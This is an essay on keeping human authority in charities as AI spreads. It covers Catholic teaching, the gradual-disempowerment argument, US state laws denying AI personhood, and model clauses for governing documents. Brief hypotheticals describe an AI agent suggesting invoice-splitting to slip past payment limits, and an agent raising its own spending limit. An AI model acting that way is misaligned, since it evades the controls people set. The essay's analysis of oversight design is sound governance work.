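On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution. Soon after his election, Leo XIV said he had taken his name partly because AI raised comparable questions.

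*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a statement on AI by two Vatican offices, teaches that human dignity comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on intelligence or achievement. It also teaches that only human beings are moral agents who can follow conscience, so people must remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. In 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that humanity would have no hope if machines took away people's ability to decide about their own lives.

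Dignity in this sense belongs equally to a man with severe dementia, who could not be a trustee. It governs how a charity should treat Leila but does not by itself settle who should decide her case. The Church answers that question with its further claim that responsibility belongs to human beings, who may not hand it to something else. A Catholic relief agency has good reason to act on this belief. Legislators may share it, but laws for people of all faiths and none need other justification too.

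### The power to refuse

The workers of 1891 had one advantage over the factory owners, who needed their labour. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies stay responsive to people partly for a similar reason: governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need staff and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less need to serve human interests. This can happen without any system rebelling, since each replacement may look sensible to the organisation that makes it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose their influence permanently.

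The evidence for this is indirect. Governments that rely on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens tend to be less democratic, for instance, but political scientists disagree about how much of that is due to the oil.

A charity executive who wants to misuse a restricted fund may need a finance officer to move the money, an assistant to alter the report and a manager to keep quiet. If ten people have to cooperate and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With two people the chance falls to 19%, and with none it is zero. These figures are only illustrative, because colleagues influence one another and an executive can replace an objector.

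In May 2025 Jake Wood resigned as head of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American-backed nonprofit, just before it began distributing food. He said its plan was incompatible with humanitarian principles such as neutrality and independence. The foundation appointed someone else and went ahead, but his resignation gave donors and the public a warning from someone who knew the plan well.

AI systems can also refuse instructions, and developers train them to reject some harmful ones. But if one model fills all ten posts, its copies will probably all refuse or all comply, which removes most of the benefit of having ten. The executive might also be able to choose a model that refuses less often.

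Human executives also entrench themselves, as Wayne LaPierre did at the National Rifle Association. Its president, Oliver North, lost his post in 2019 after questioning its spending. Trustees could find it much easier to switch off an AI chief executive than to dismiss a popular founder. Staff who can refuse a bad order can also obstruct a good one, such as an order to close a programme that doesn't work.

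This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human control is safe in itself. But LaPierre still depended on people, and North later testified at the trial. An AI executive with no ambition could become hard to remove simply because nobody else remembered how to do the work. Cordelli describes this happening to governments that outsource, where officials who stop performing a function lose the ability to perform it, and then the ability to supervise those who do. After five years, the trustees might not dare to switch the system off, even though they would still have the legal power to do so.

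One small charity with an AI executive would make no noticeable difference to the distribution of power. Cordelli makes a similar point about privatisation, arguing that single contracts may be harmless until there are enough of them to threaten self-government. A charity that keeps its human staff for the sake of society bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit, which comes only if many others do the same. The concern about power therefore supports a general rule more strongly than it supports restraint by any one board. Addressing it also would not require a person to decide every grant, only enough people in posts where their refusal would matter.

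Delegation matters more for charities than their size suggests, because some of them exist to hold governments and companies to account. A privacy charity, for example, could not campaign very freely against the company whose AI model ran its office.

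## What do laws declaring AI systems non-sentient do?

Only legislators can impose a general rule against AI executives, and some in the United States have tried. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, but none of these laws mentions sentience or corporate office. Broader bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from running organisations. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) did not include any of these bills in its list of enacted laws.

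### The four personhood laws

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, and AI was an afterthought. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes hearings at which the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of an orangutan with legal rights and a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have had workers' rights. Farming businesses had told her they feared personhood for animals. When a colleague asked whether Idaho had any such problem, she said it did not and called the bill "proactive". Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which, read literally, included human beings and arguably corporations. A week later she returned with a version that specified "nonhuman" animals and protected corporations.

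| State | Year | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Nobody may grant personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The word "person" in state statutes does not include AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Courts, the legislature and other public bodies may not grant AI legal personhood or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | The word "person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines |

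Of the four laws, only Idaho's and Utah's ban AI personhood, though AI Frontiers describes all four as bans. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines a word, as Liebman points out, and so does Tennessee's law. Judges use a definition to interpret other statutes, but it does not forbid anyone from giving AI systems rights.

Utah's law is the most thorough. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) lists 11 things that cannot be granted legal personhood, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, so a court could not give an AI system even the limited status of a corporation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list. In *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman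 Rights Project asks a court to hold Utah's law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in mid-2026.

Tennessee's law passed the state House by 93 votes to 2 and took effect as a public act in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Its House sponsor, Michele Reneau, cited companies "exploring AI 'CEOs'" among her reasons in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law's definition of "person" affects who can be chief executive only where another Tennessee statute reserves the post for a "person".

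All four laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal personhood to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future.

### Can something that is not a person still run a company?

The personhood laws do not settle whether executive authority can be delegated to AI systems, as AI Frontiers points out. A company is itself a legal person, so the software that directs it does not need to be one. Shawn Bayern's design for a company with no members relies on this, and whether it works depends on company law, which the four statutes do not change. Under these statutes, a charity's board can also still use AI agents as tools for almost any work it may lawfully delegate.

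Idaho's law is the least clear on this point. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) preserves the personhood of any "legal or business entity" that state law recognised before July 2022. The sensible reading is that this protects the *types* of entity that existed then, so an ordinary limited liability company formed in 2026 would keep its personhood even if software runs it. A new type of company designed for AI agents, such as the proposed A-corp, would fall outside the clause, and an opponent could argue that creating one would indirectly grant personhood to AI.

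Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI, and wants the state to repeal the ban. Courts could avoid most of the conflict by treating a company as separate from its software, just as they treat it as separate from its human managers.

### The bills that have not passed

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced Ohio's House Bill 469 in September 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, supported the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

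The Missouri General Assembly had two similar bills. Senator Moon's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* follows Ohio's wording closely. The *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, which a House committee made by combining two other bills, has the same ban on AI officers and directors but looser rules on liability. Both were meant to apply from 28 August 2026, and neither was on AI Frontiers' list a few days later. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959, which would have declared AI systems non-sentient and banned them from marrying or holding corporate office, also failed.

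Among the bills not enacted, Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 came closest to becoming law. It would have denied AI systems personhood, and the state House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that a Senate committee recommended it in April. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records its last step, on 21 April, as placement on the general order, the list of bills awaiting floor debate. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that his AI bills "got caught up in the Senate" and that he would look for ways to revive some of the ideas.

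President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discourages states from regulating AI, may make such bills harder to pass. Maynard thinks his bill would have complied with the order because it did not regulate how businesses use AI. The Ohio and Missouri bills are more likely to conflict with the order because they would require any organisation that uses an AI system to oversee it.

### Whom Ohio's ban on office covers

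Section 1357.04 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* bars AI systems from being designated or appointed to, or serving in, the position of "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any appointment that breaks this rule "is void and has no legal effect".

The legislature's research office describes this section of Ohio's H.B. 469 as barring AI systems from leadership positions in "a business entity" (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*), but the bill's wording is broader. Most American charities are nonprofit corporations, so the ban would also prevent a typical Ohio food bank from appointing an AI director. It is less clear whether the ban covers charitable trusts, because lawyers have traditionally regarded a trust as a relationship rather than an entity, and the section does not mention trustees. But the next section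 bars AI systems from holding title to property, which a trustee has to do.

Lawyers would argue most about the phrase "similar role". Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those already listed. Officers, directors and managers of limited liability companies have authority to make decisions for an organisation. So do general partners and voting members of board committees. An AI observer with no vote, such as the one at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company, probably does not.

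"Manager" could also mean anyone who supervises staff. On that reading, Ohio's bill would forbid an AI agent to assign work to an intern, as one did at the start-up HurumoAI. But Section 1357.05 suggests a narrower meaning, because it attributes assets "managed" by an AI system to the person responsible for the system. The drafters evidently expected AI systems to keep managing assets without holding the position of manager.

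The word "serve", however, may be there to include a system that does the job without the title, since designation and appointment already cover the formal ways of filling a post. On that reading, a charity that left its chief executive's post empty and gave all the work to an AI agent might be breaking the law. But the section voids only appointments, and the charity would have made none for a court to undo. The bill also sets no fine for a breach.

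### What happens to decisions already made?

Suppose the hardship charity is an Ohio nonprofit corporation with five board seats, held for a year by four people and an AI system. A court then holds that the system's appointment is void. The bill doesn't cover the decisions the board made that year, so the obvious approach is to recount the votes without the system's. A quorum is three, whether that means a majority of the five seats or of the four people.

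| Original vote, with the AI system in favour | Vote without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 | The motion still passes |
| 3 to 2 | 2 to 2 | The motion fails |
| 3 to 0, with two people absent | 2 to 0 | The meeting had no quorum |

Members of most boards nearly always agree, so the lack of a quorum would cause more trouble than close votes. The human directors could repair much of the damage by meeting again and adopting the same decisions, though this would not easily repair a decision someone had already relied on, such as the sale of a building.

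The count does not help if the AI system was the chief executive, because an executive decides alone. If the system ordered 10,000 blankets and the charity wanted to refuse delivery, the charity might argue that its chief executive never legally existed. A court would probably make it pay anyway, because the section voids the appointment but not the order, and the system would still be the charity's tool. A ruling for the charity would also invite abuse, since any organisation could appoint an AI purchasing officer and then disown its bad deals.

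Courts have long faced a similar problem with human office-holders whose appointments were defective. Under the de facto officer doctrine, outsiders can often rely on the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office. The doctrine developed for people, but the blanket supplier relied on appearances in the same way.

Refused grants are harder to sort out. If the AI system turned down 150 families, no one with authority considered their applications, so the directors should review them. The bill would not require this, and the families might never learn that the appointment was void.

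Voiding an AI system's appointment could therefore matter a good deal if the system had one of five votes, but not much if it ran the charity's daily business.

### A chief executive who obeys the system

The charity could respond by appointing a human chief executive, Dana, who carries out whatever the AI system recommends. The ban on office would almost certainly not apply, because Dana would be serving as chief executive and nobody would have designated or appointed the system. Section 1357.06 also treats an AI system's "recommendation" as something an organisation may use, provided that the owner or user answers for any harm.

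To extend the ban to this arrangement, a court would have to hold that the system serves in a "similar role" because Dana always obeys it. The court would then have to decide how much obedience brings a system under the ban. Dana might follow 95% of the recommendations after careful thought because they are good, while a lazier executive follows 80% without reading them. The bill contains no test to distinguish these cases.

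Section 1357.07 is more relevant to Dana. It requires the owner of an AI system to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" if the system's outputs could affect people's welfare or property. An "owner" includes any organisation that deploys or operates the system, so the charity would be an owner even if it only rented the software. If Dana approved a harmful decision without reading it, a court could find the charity negligent. Unlike the ban on office, the duty of oversight depends on what people at the charity actually do.

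The Missouri House version weakens that duty. An organisation can show proper oversight by following the AI risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. An organisation that meets the standard also escapes punitive damages and criminal liability, even if it was grossly negligent. A charity with an excellent written risk policy might be better protected than a charity with no policy whose chief executive read every file.

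### The sponsors' reasons

Maynard mainly wants to stop companies from blaming their machines. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he argues that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". Two law professors in the same article share this concern. One of them, Sital Kalantry, says that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might be unable to hold its maker liable.

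This is a good reason not to grant AI systems personhood carelessly, but the personhood laws do little about the ways companies can already avoid paying. A company can put its AI system in a subsidiary with hardly any money. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former federal judge, explains in the article that one legal person can own another and that liability does not always pass up to the owner.

Moon's bill in Missouri would let courts pierce the corporate veil and make a parent company pay if someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled the AI system through the subsidiary. Ohio's bill lists the same three situations but is less generous to victims, because the parent owes nothing under this doctrine unless the victim proves one of them.

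Other reasons are religious. Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor in Tennessee, wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". Claggett appeals to *imago Dei*, the doctrine that human beings alone are made in God's image. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human", and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient".

Claggett's example works against the second claim. A talking donkey would not be human, but it would be sentient, like any other donkey. Someone who believes that only humans bear God's image can consistently think that donkeys feel pain, and could think the same of some future machine. The doctrine may support reserving offices for humans, but it does not show that AI systems feel nothing.

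### Can a legislature settle the question?

Critics object that the bills give a legal answer to an open scientific question. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost of the organisation The Harder Problem cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects that a declaration would be worded the same way whether it was true or false, and would have no built-in way to be corrected.

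Ohio's bill declares AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". A defender could reply that this isn't a scientific claim, since statutes often require courts to treat something as true whether or not it is. That defence fits the declaration, but it fits less well with the next sentence, under which nobody may consider an AI system to possess consciousness. Claggett also doesn't mean the declaration that way, since he evidently thinks it is true.

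A later legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so Rost's further claim that they close the question permanently is too strong. Even Utah's law, which lists the legislature among the bodies it binds, cannot prevent its own repeal. But repeal takes effort, and even one with broad support could stall. In Oklahoma, a bill passed one chamber by 94 votes to 2 and still died in the other. Rost suggests that each ban should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies, which advises the American government on science, should trigger a review.

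AI Frontiers objects on more practical grounds that a ban now would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI property and contract rights before anyone had tested it. It favours narrower bans aimed at particular dangers, such as AI systems voting. By that standard, a ban on AI systems holding office in charities is easier to defend than a ban on every kind of legal status. The narrower ban leaves other experiments open, and if it proves to be a mistake, charities can still use AI systems as advisers until it is repealed.

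### Does the declaration of non-sentience add anything?

Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from office even without declaring them non-sentient, because section 1357.04 names them directly. Separate sections would still deny them personhood, marriage and property, and place liability on their owners and users. Even if scientists found that an AI system could suffer, the bill would still prevent it from becoming a director.

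A law that only declared AI systems non-sentient would not by itself bar them from office. A trust company is not sentient either, yet it can lawfully be a trustee. A court could therefore accept that an AI system feels nothing and still have to decide whether other law excludes it from office.

The declaration might have some minor effects. A judge unsure how broadly to read "similar role" might infer from the declaration that legislators wanted sentient beings in charge, and so read the phrase more broadly. The declaration could also restrict the purposes charities can pursue. If a donor founded an Ohio charity to protect AI systems from suffering, the state's attorney general could argue that such suffering does not exist for any purpose under Ohio law, so the charity had no beneficiaries. A court might let the charity fund research into whether AI systems can suffer but stop it from spending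 money on their comfort.

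## How can a human-authority requirement be written into governing documents?

A charity's founders or board can keep executive authority with people by requiring it in the charity's governing documents, without a new statute. Many statutes reserve directorships for individuals, but few do the same for chief executives or limit what a board may delegate to software. To fill that gap, the founders or board have to choose which document to use, draft the rule, and decide what reason to give for it and how strict to make it.

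### What regulators expect

Charity regulators have published principles on AI but leave boards to draft their own provisions. The Charity Commission for England and Wales said in a 2024 article that it is vital that trustees do not delegate decision-making to AI. It expects human oversight both to prevent serious errors and because "the human touch" matters to how many charities treat the people they serve. It did not plan to issue separate guidance on AI, and Mondaq reports that this had not changed in 2026. According to Withers' *Revised CC20- Charity Fundraising*, the Commission's fundraising guidance has mentioned AI writing tools since February 2026.

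Australia's national charity commission, the ACNC, similarly says that AI should enhance human decision-making and not replace it. Canada has no federal AI statute, because the bill that would have created one lapsed. McEachren argues in *Stewardship in the algorithm age* that Canadian charity boards should therefore set their own rules now.

In *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, the Fundraising Regulator tells UK charities to agree an AI policy before they use any AI tool for fundraising, and recommends that they publish it. It also warns boards not to leave knowledge of AI to one or two trustees. Many charities will be writing the policy late, because 76% were already using AI in 2025, up from 61% the year before, according to a survey cited by James in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*.

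More guidance may follow. The Charity Commission's *Joint communique from International Charity Regulator leaders* (2026) records that regulators from nine nations agreed in October 2026 to set up a working group on digital transformation and AI. So far they have promised to share experience and explore how AI could help their own work, but not to draft model rules for charities.

### Which document?

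A human-authority requirement will not restrain the board for long if the board can easily change it. The usual places to put the requirement are below, ordered from hardest to easiest to change.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles or trust deed | The board together with any voting members, or the trustees of a trust; some changes need a regulator's consent | Directors, members, and the attorney general or charity regulator, through the courts |
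| Bylaws | Whoever the bylaws name, often the board alone | Mainly directors and members |
| Board resolution | A majority of the board at any meeting | The board itself |
| Schedule of delegated powers | The board, or the chief executive if the board allows it | The board and managers, through supervision and discipline |
| Employment or grant agreement | The two parties to it | Either party, by suing or ending the agreement |

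Florida's new nonprofit law, in force since July 2026, treats articles and bylaws differently. FNA's *Florida Nonprofit Corporation Act Webinar Questions from June 25, 2026* (2026), from a state association of nonprofits, explains that the board adopts a change to the articles, the voting members, if there are any, must approve it, and the corporation files it with the state, where anyone can read it. Bylaws change by whatever procedure they contain, and the corporation does not file them.

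Articles give less protection when the same few people are both trustees and members. The members of an English charitable company can change its articles by a 75% vote, and at many charities the only members are the trustees. The articles can set stricter conditions for amendment, but the members can still change them if they all agree.

An agreement comes last because a charity can write each new one differently without a vote. Once both sides have signed, though, the charity cannot change it alone, which makes a grant agreement surprisingly strong. The Charity Commission's *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making* says that grant-making charities must have a written agreement and should monitor whether the recipient keeps to it. A foundation could make human approval of spending one of the terms. It would have a reason to check compliance and could withhold money if the recipient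 broke the term.

Few other people are likely to check. According to FNA, enforcement in Florida is driven mostly by complaints, and no regulator routinely checks whether nonprofits follow their bylaws. A founder who wants an outside enforcer could make another nonprofit the corporation's member and require its consent to any change in the rule. Parent organisations already control subsidiaries this way. The outside member could also sue on the corporation's behalf.

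Dividing the rule among several documents makes sense. The articles can contain the principle that people hold executive authority, the bylaws can list the decisions that only people may make, and a schedule can set the dollar limits, which will need changing as prices rise. FNA similarly advises putting the authority to set membership fees in the articles or bylaws and keeping the price list in a policy.

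One drafting mistake is to protect the theory behind a human-authority requirement more strongly than the requirement itself. In April 2026, 5QLN (2026), an open-source project with its own symbolic "grammar" for how people and AI systems should work together, published draft bylaws for a Delaware nonprofit. It calls them a research experiment and may never incorporate the organisation. The bylaws require people to make "every material decision" and bar AI tools from casting votes or issuing binding decisions. Two-thirds of the directors can amend that section at a meeting with 30 days' notice, so four directors on a board of five could repeal it. Amending the nine lines of symbols on the first page, which express the theory behind the section, requires a unanimous vote.

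### Defining an AI system

The definition of AI has to include a language model that drafts grant decisions and exclude a spreadsheet the treasurer uses to add up receipts. If it is too broad, much of the charity's routine work will breach the rule and staff will learn to ignore it. The Fundraising Regulator defines AI as computer-based systems, with varying levels of autonomy, that "can carry out tasks that humans normally carry out". This works in guidance about taking care, but in a clause that cancels decisions it could include payroll software.

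The European Union's AI Act has a narrower test, which the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains. An AI system must *infer* how to produce its outputs, so software that only applies rules written by people does not count. A system can qualify even if it stops learning after its release. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system* gives Excel formulas as an example of what the Commission excludes, and the National Law Review lists spreadsheets, dashboards and databases. The ACNC's *Use of artificial intelligence transparency statement* adopts nearly the same definition for the Australian regulator's own work.

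The boundary is still disputed. The Commission would exclude some uses of logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome from past cases. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Act covers the method when it helps decide who is eligible for public benefits. A charity faces the same problem if it ranks applicants for help using a simple formula fitted to ten years of past awards, because nobody there may be able to explain why one family scores lower than another.

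A charity could settle the matter by asking where the software's method came from.

> "AI system" means software that produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions by a method derived wholly or partly from data. Software that only applies rules and weights chosen by people is not an AI system.

A spreadsheet that adds up points set by the trustees, such as three for a family with no heating and two for each child, falls outside this definition. If a statistical program worked out the points from past awards, the scoring is covered. A spreadsheet function that sends text to a language model is also covered, but the rest of the spreadsheet is not. The Commission also counts older "expert systems", which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded. The draft leaves many of those out because a trustee can read their rules.

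### Offices and reserved powers

The next part of the clause says who may hold a position of authority.

> Only a human being may serve as a director, voting committee member, chief executive or treasurer, or hold any other post with power to bind the charity. Nobody in such a post may agree to follow an AI system's recommendations as a matter of course.

The first sentence mostly affects posts below the board, which the charity should name because statutes may not. FNA points out that the Florida Act never defines "officer", so a nonprofit's bylaws determine who is one. Officers in Florida have a legal duty to report material information and probable breaches of law to their superiors or the board. The words "human being" also prevent a company from holding the post and letting software make its decisions. A charity that wants a bank as its trustee would need an exception.

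The second sentence is aimed at a chief executive like Dana in the Ohio example, who does whatever the system recommends. A breach would be hard to prove, but the sentence stops a board from openly appointing someone on those terms.

Reserved powers keep the most important decisions with named people, whatever else the charity delegates.

> Only the board, or a human being the board names for the purpose, may:
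>
> (a) adopt the budget or spend outside it;
> (b) hire, discipline or dismiss anyone;
> (c) open or close a programme;
> (d) set the criteria for who receives help, or decide a disputed refusal;
> (e) borrow, sell land, or release money from a restricted gift;
> (f) start or settle a legal claim; or
> (g) give an AI system access to money, accounts or personal data, or change its limits.

Item (g) is easy to forget, but without it a junior member of staff could double an agent's spending limit in a settings menu, or the agent might have enough access to do so itself. Choosing the product is a separate decision. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Governance and AI* recommends that the board leave the choice of tools to staff and make sure they have considered mission, law and risk. *Cause and effect*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, treats the decision to adopt AI as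 one for the board. Under item (g), staff can choose the software, but the board or its nominee sets its permissions.

Item (d) reflects what the public seems to care about. Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support* reports a December 2025 survey of 3,000 UK adults. On charities' use of AI in general, 36% felt positive, 37% were unsure and 27% felt negative. The researchers concluded that charities would risk trust by letting AI influence who receives help. The survey does not show that donors would stop giving, but a charity can reserve these decisions for people with little extra work if it has few disputed cases.

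A list of reserved powers has to agree with the rest of the document. 5QLN's draft reserves grant decisions for people only "above a threshold", which suggests that an AI system could make the smaller ones. A later paragraph forbids AI tools from issuing any decision that binds the organisation. A staff member who wanted to automate $100 grants could not tell which provision to follow. The word "material" is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide whether a decision is material before anyone knows who may make it. Named categories and dollar amounts are cruder but easier to apply.

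### Delegation and records

Authority usually passes from people to AI systems in small steps. For example, the board delegates purchasing to the chief executive, who delegates it to an operations manager, who sets up an AI agent, which divides the work among other agents. Each step may look reasonable to the person who takes it.

> A person who holds a power may use an AI system to prepare or carry out a decision, but not to make it. Nobody may pass on a delegated power unless the document that granted it allows this. An AI system may not give another AI system access or authority that a human being has not approved.

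Travers Smith, a law firm that advises British pension trustees, states the first of these rules as existing law. It says that trustees cannot delegate decisions to AI and that any decision involving AI remains theirs. A charity with wider powers to delegate may not face such a clear legal bar, so it needs the clause more. It should also put the same terms in its supplier contracts. Otherwise, a payroll or grants firm could hand the charity's decisions to an AI agent without the board's knowledge.

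The distinction between making a decision and carrying it out needs a record to support it.

> For each reserved decision, and each payment above the AI system's limit, the charity must record which human being decided and why. If an AI system contributed, the record must state what it recommended and what the person checked.

The Charity Commission tells trustees to keep an accurate record of their decisions and how they made them. The guidance for pension trustees is more detailed. *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026) announced the Pensions Regulator's initial expectations in May 2026, and fuller guidance followed. According to Mayer Brown's summary, when AI significantly influences a decision, trustees should be able to explain which service they used, what it relied on, what checks people made, why they accepted or rejected the output, and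 who decided. The guidance creates no new legal duties and does not apply to charities, but a charity could use the list with few changes.

A useful entry might read: "Maria Ortiz approved $18,400 for a new compressor on 4 March. The AI system compared three quotes and recommended the cheapest. She telephoned all three firms and chose the second cheapest, because the cheapest could not deliver before May." An entry that read "AI output reviewed and approved" would pass a careless audit, but it would not show who made the decision, what they checked or why they chose as they did. Even the longer entry does not prove that the review it describes took place.

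The amount staff must write about a decision should be in proportion to its importance. If they have to write three sentences about every minor decision, such as where to send a box of bananas, they will soon paste in the same three sentences or have an AI system write them.

### Breaches, vacancies and review

An AI system will eventually do something the clause forbids. Treating the act as void could hurt people who did nothing wrong.

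> A decision made in breach of these rules has no authority within the charity. The board must confirm, change or reverse it within 30 days of learning of it. These rules do not take away the rights of anyone who dealt with the charity in good faith and did not know of the breach.

The last sentence protects outsiders, such as a supplier who fills an order that an AI agent had no authority to place. The law often protects them anyway. For an English charitable company, section 42 of the Companies Act 2006 preserves the usual protection for someone who either does not know that the company is a charity, or gives full value and does not know that the directors lacked the power to act.

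A family that receives a grant gives nothing in return and usually knows that it is dealing with a charity, so section 42 may not protect it. The charity could add to its governing document that a grant to an eligible person remains valid unless that person obtained it dishonestly. Trustees would then not have to ask a family to return money it has already spent on food.

Breaching a human-authority clause could have consequences for people inside the charity. The Charity Commission's *Unmanaged conflicts of interest increase risk of financial abuse in charities* warns that decisions made with an unmanaged conflict may be legally invalid, and that trustees may have to cover the loss together. A court could treat trustees who ignored their own limits on AI similarly. The clause can also make a breach a disciplinary matter for the person who gave the system too much access, who is often easier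 to identify than whoever should have noticed the payment.

Vacancies are a less obvious risk. If the treasurer resigns and nobody takes over her approvals, staff will be tempted to let the AI agent make them until the board meets, and the arrangement may last for months.

> If an office-holder leaves or cannot act, the deputy named in the schedule takes over the office's powers or, if the deputy cannot act, the chair does. If none of them can act, an AI system may, for up to 30 days, continue payments that a human has already approved, but it may not begin anything new.

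Florida's rules let the remaining directors fill a vacancy even when too few are left for a quorum, though a nonprofit with charitable tax status must have at least three directors. 5QLN's draft also lets the remaining directors fill a vacancy without a quorum. Neither provision works if no directors remain, so the articles might also let a named outside body, such as a local community foundation, appoint new ones.

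Governing documents also need to cover what happens if the AI fails or becomes unavailable, and the principles that Mayer Brown reports include a plan for this. A charity that kept two people in practice at making payments by hand would be ready for such a failure, and would find it easier to switch the system off deliberately.

The last part is a date.

> The board must review these rules by 31 December 2028 and every two years after that. They remain in force until the charity amends them.

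The second sentence matters more than the first. In a charity, automatic expiry would transfer authority to software whenever a busy board forgot a deadline. Expiry may suit a statute, because a legislature should have to justify keeping a ban. In its review, the board could look at how often people overruled the system, which of its errors reached the public, and how much staff time the rules had taken.

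### What reason should the clause give?

Many governing documents explain their rules in a sentence or two. A charity could base its requirement on what AI systems are:

> Because AI systems are not sentient, only human beings may exercise executive authority in this charity.

Or it could base the requirement on what the people in charge must be able to do:

> Only human beings may exercise executive authority in this charity, because whoever exercises it must be able to answer questions about its use, have it taken away, and bear legal responsibility for its misuse. This rule applies whether or not any AI system is conscious or sentient.

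Today the two versions have the same effect. They would age differently.

| If this happens | Non-sentience as the reason | Accountability as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists find strong evidence that an AI system is sentient | The reason fails for that system | No change |
| Scientists remain divided for decades | Nobody can show that the reason is true | No change |
| A legislature lets AI systems own property and be sued | No change | The reason weakens, and the board should look at it again |
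| Insurers agree to cover everything an AI executive does | No change | Victims get paid, but nobody new answers questions or loses a post |

A false reason would not necessarily defeat the first version, because courts usually apply clear words even if the explanation beside them turns out to be wrong. But they look to the explanation when the words are unclear, and a director who wanted an AI chief executive could use the mistaken explanation to argue for repeal. If the document said "for as long as AI systems are not sentient" instead of "because AI systems are not sentient", the reason would become a condition, and the rule could end on a day that nobody was able to identify.

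5QLN's draft is close to the first version. It places people and AI systems in separate domains, human consciousness and processed knowledge, and forbids its AI tools to claim access to "the human domain of genuine not-knowing". If directors stopped believing in that division, the section would give them little other reason why people must make the decisions. They would also need a unanimous vote to remove the lines describing the division.

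The accountability version can also become out of date, but when it does, something relevant to running a charity has changed. If an AI system could one day be sued, dismissed and made to pay from its own funds, a board ought to reconsider the requirement. The pensions guidance is also based on accountability: it keeps trustees accountable for everything done for the scheme and makes no claim about what AI systems feel.

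Some charities may want to require human authority for reasons other than accountability. A religious charity may hold that responsibility belongs to human beings no matter how machines develop, and a befriending service may think that its whole value lies in one person's attention to another. These charities should state their actual reason, because a charity that borrowed the accountability wording because it sounded neutral could be bound by an argument it never believed.

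### A payment schedule for a food charity

An imaginary American food charity spends $4 million a year on food, vans and a warehouse. Its board wants an AI agent to handle routine bills and adopts this schedule.

| Payment | Who decides |
|---|---|
| An invoice of up to $2,000, within the budget and from an approved supplier | The AI agent may pay it |
| A budgeted payment above $2,000 and up to $50,000 | An officer |
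| Any payment above $50,000 or outside the budget | The board |

An AI agent can match each invoice to a delivery and pay it without breaching the ban on AI decision-making, because people have already set the budget and chosen the supplier.

Splitting a large payment into smaller ones can get around the schedule's limits. For example, a refrigeration firm agrees to rebuild the cold store for $20,000, which an officer should approve, but sends ten invoices for $2,000 each. The firm may have noticed that small invoices get paid the same day, or the agent may have suggested splitting the bill to get the work done. Each invoice is within the agent's limit, so the full $20,000 is paid without any officer seeing it. An officer could similarly make ten payments of $50,000, spending $500,000, an eighth of the annual budget, without a board vote.

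One more rule repairs most of this.

> When applying these limits, the charity must add together all payments to the same payee, or to payees under common control, in any 30-day period. If a payment would take the total above a limit, whoever decides at the next level must approve it.

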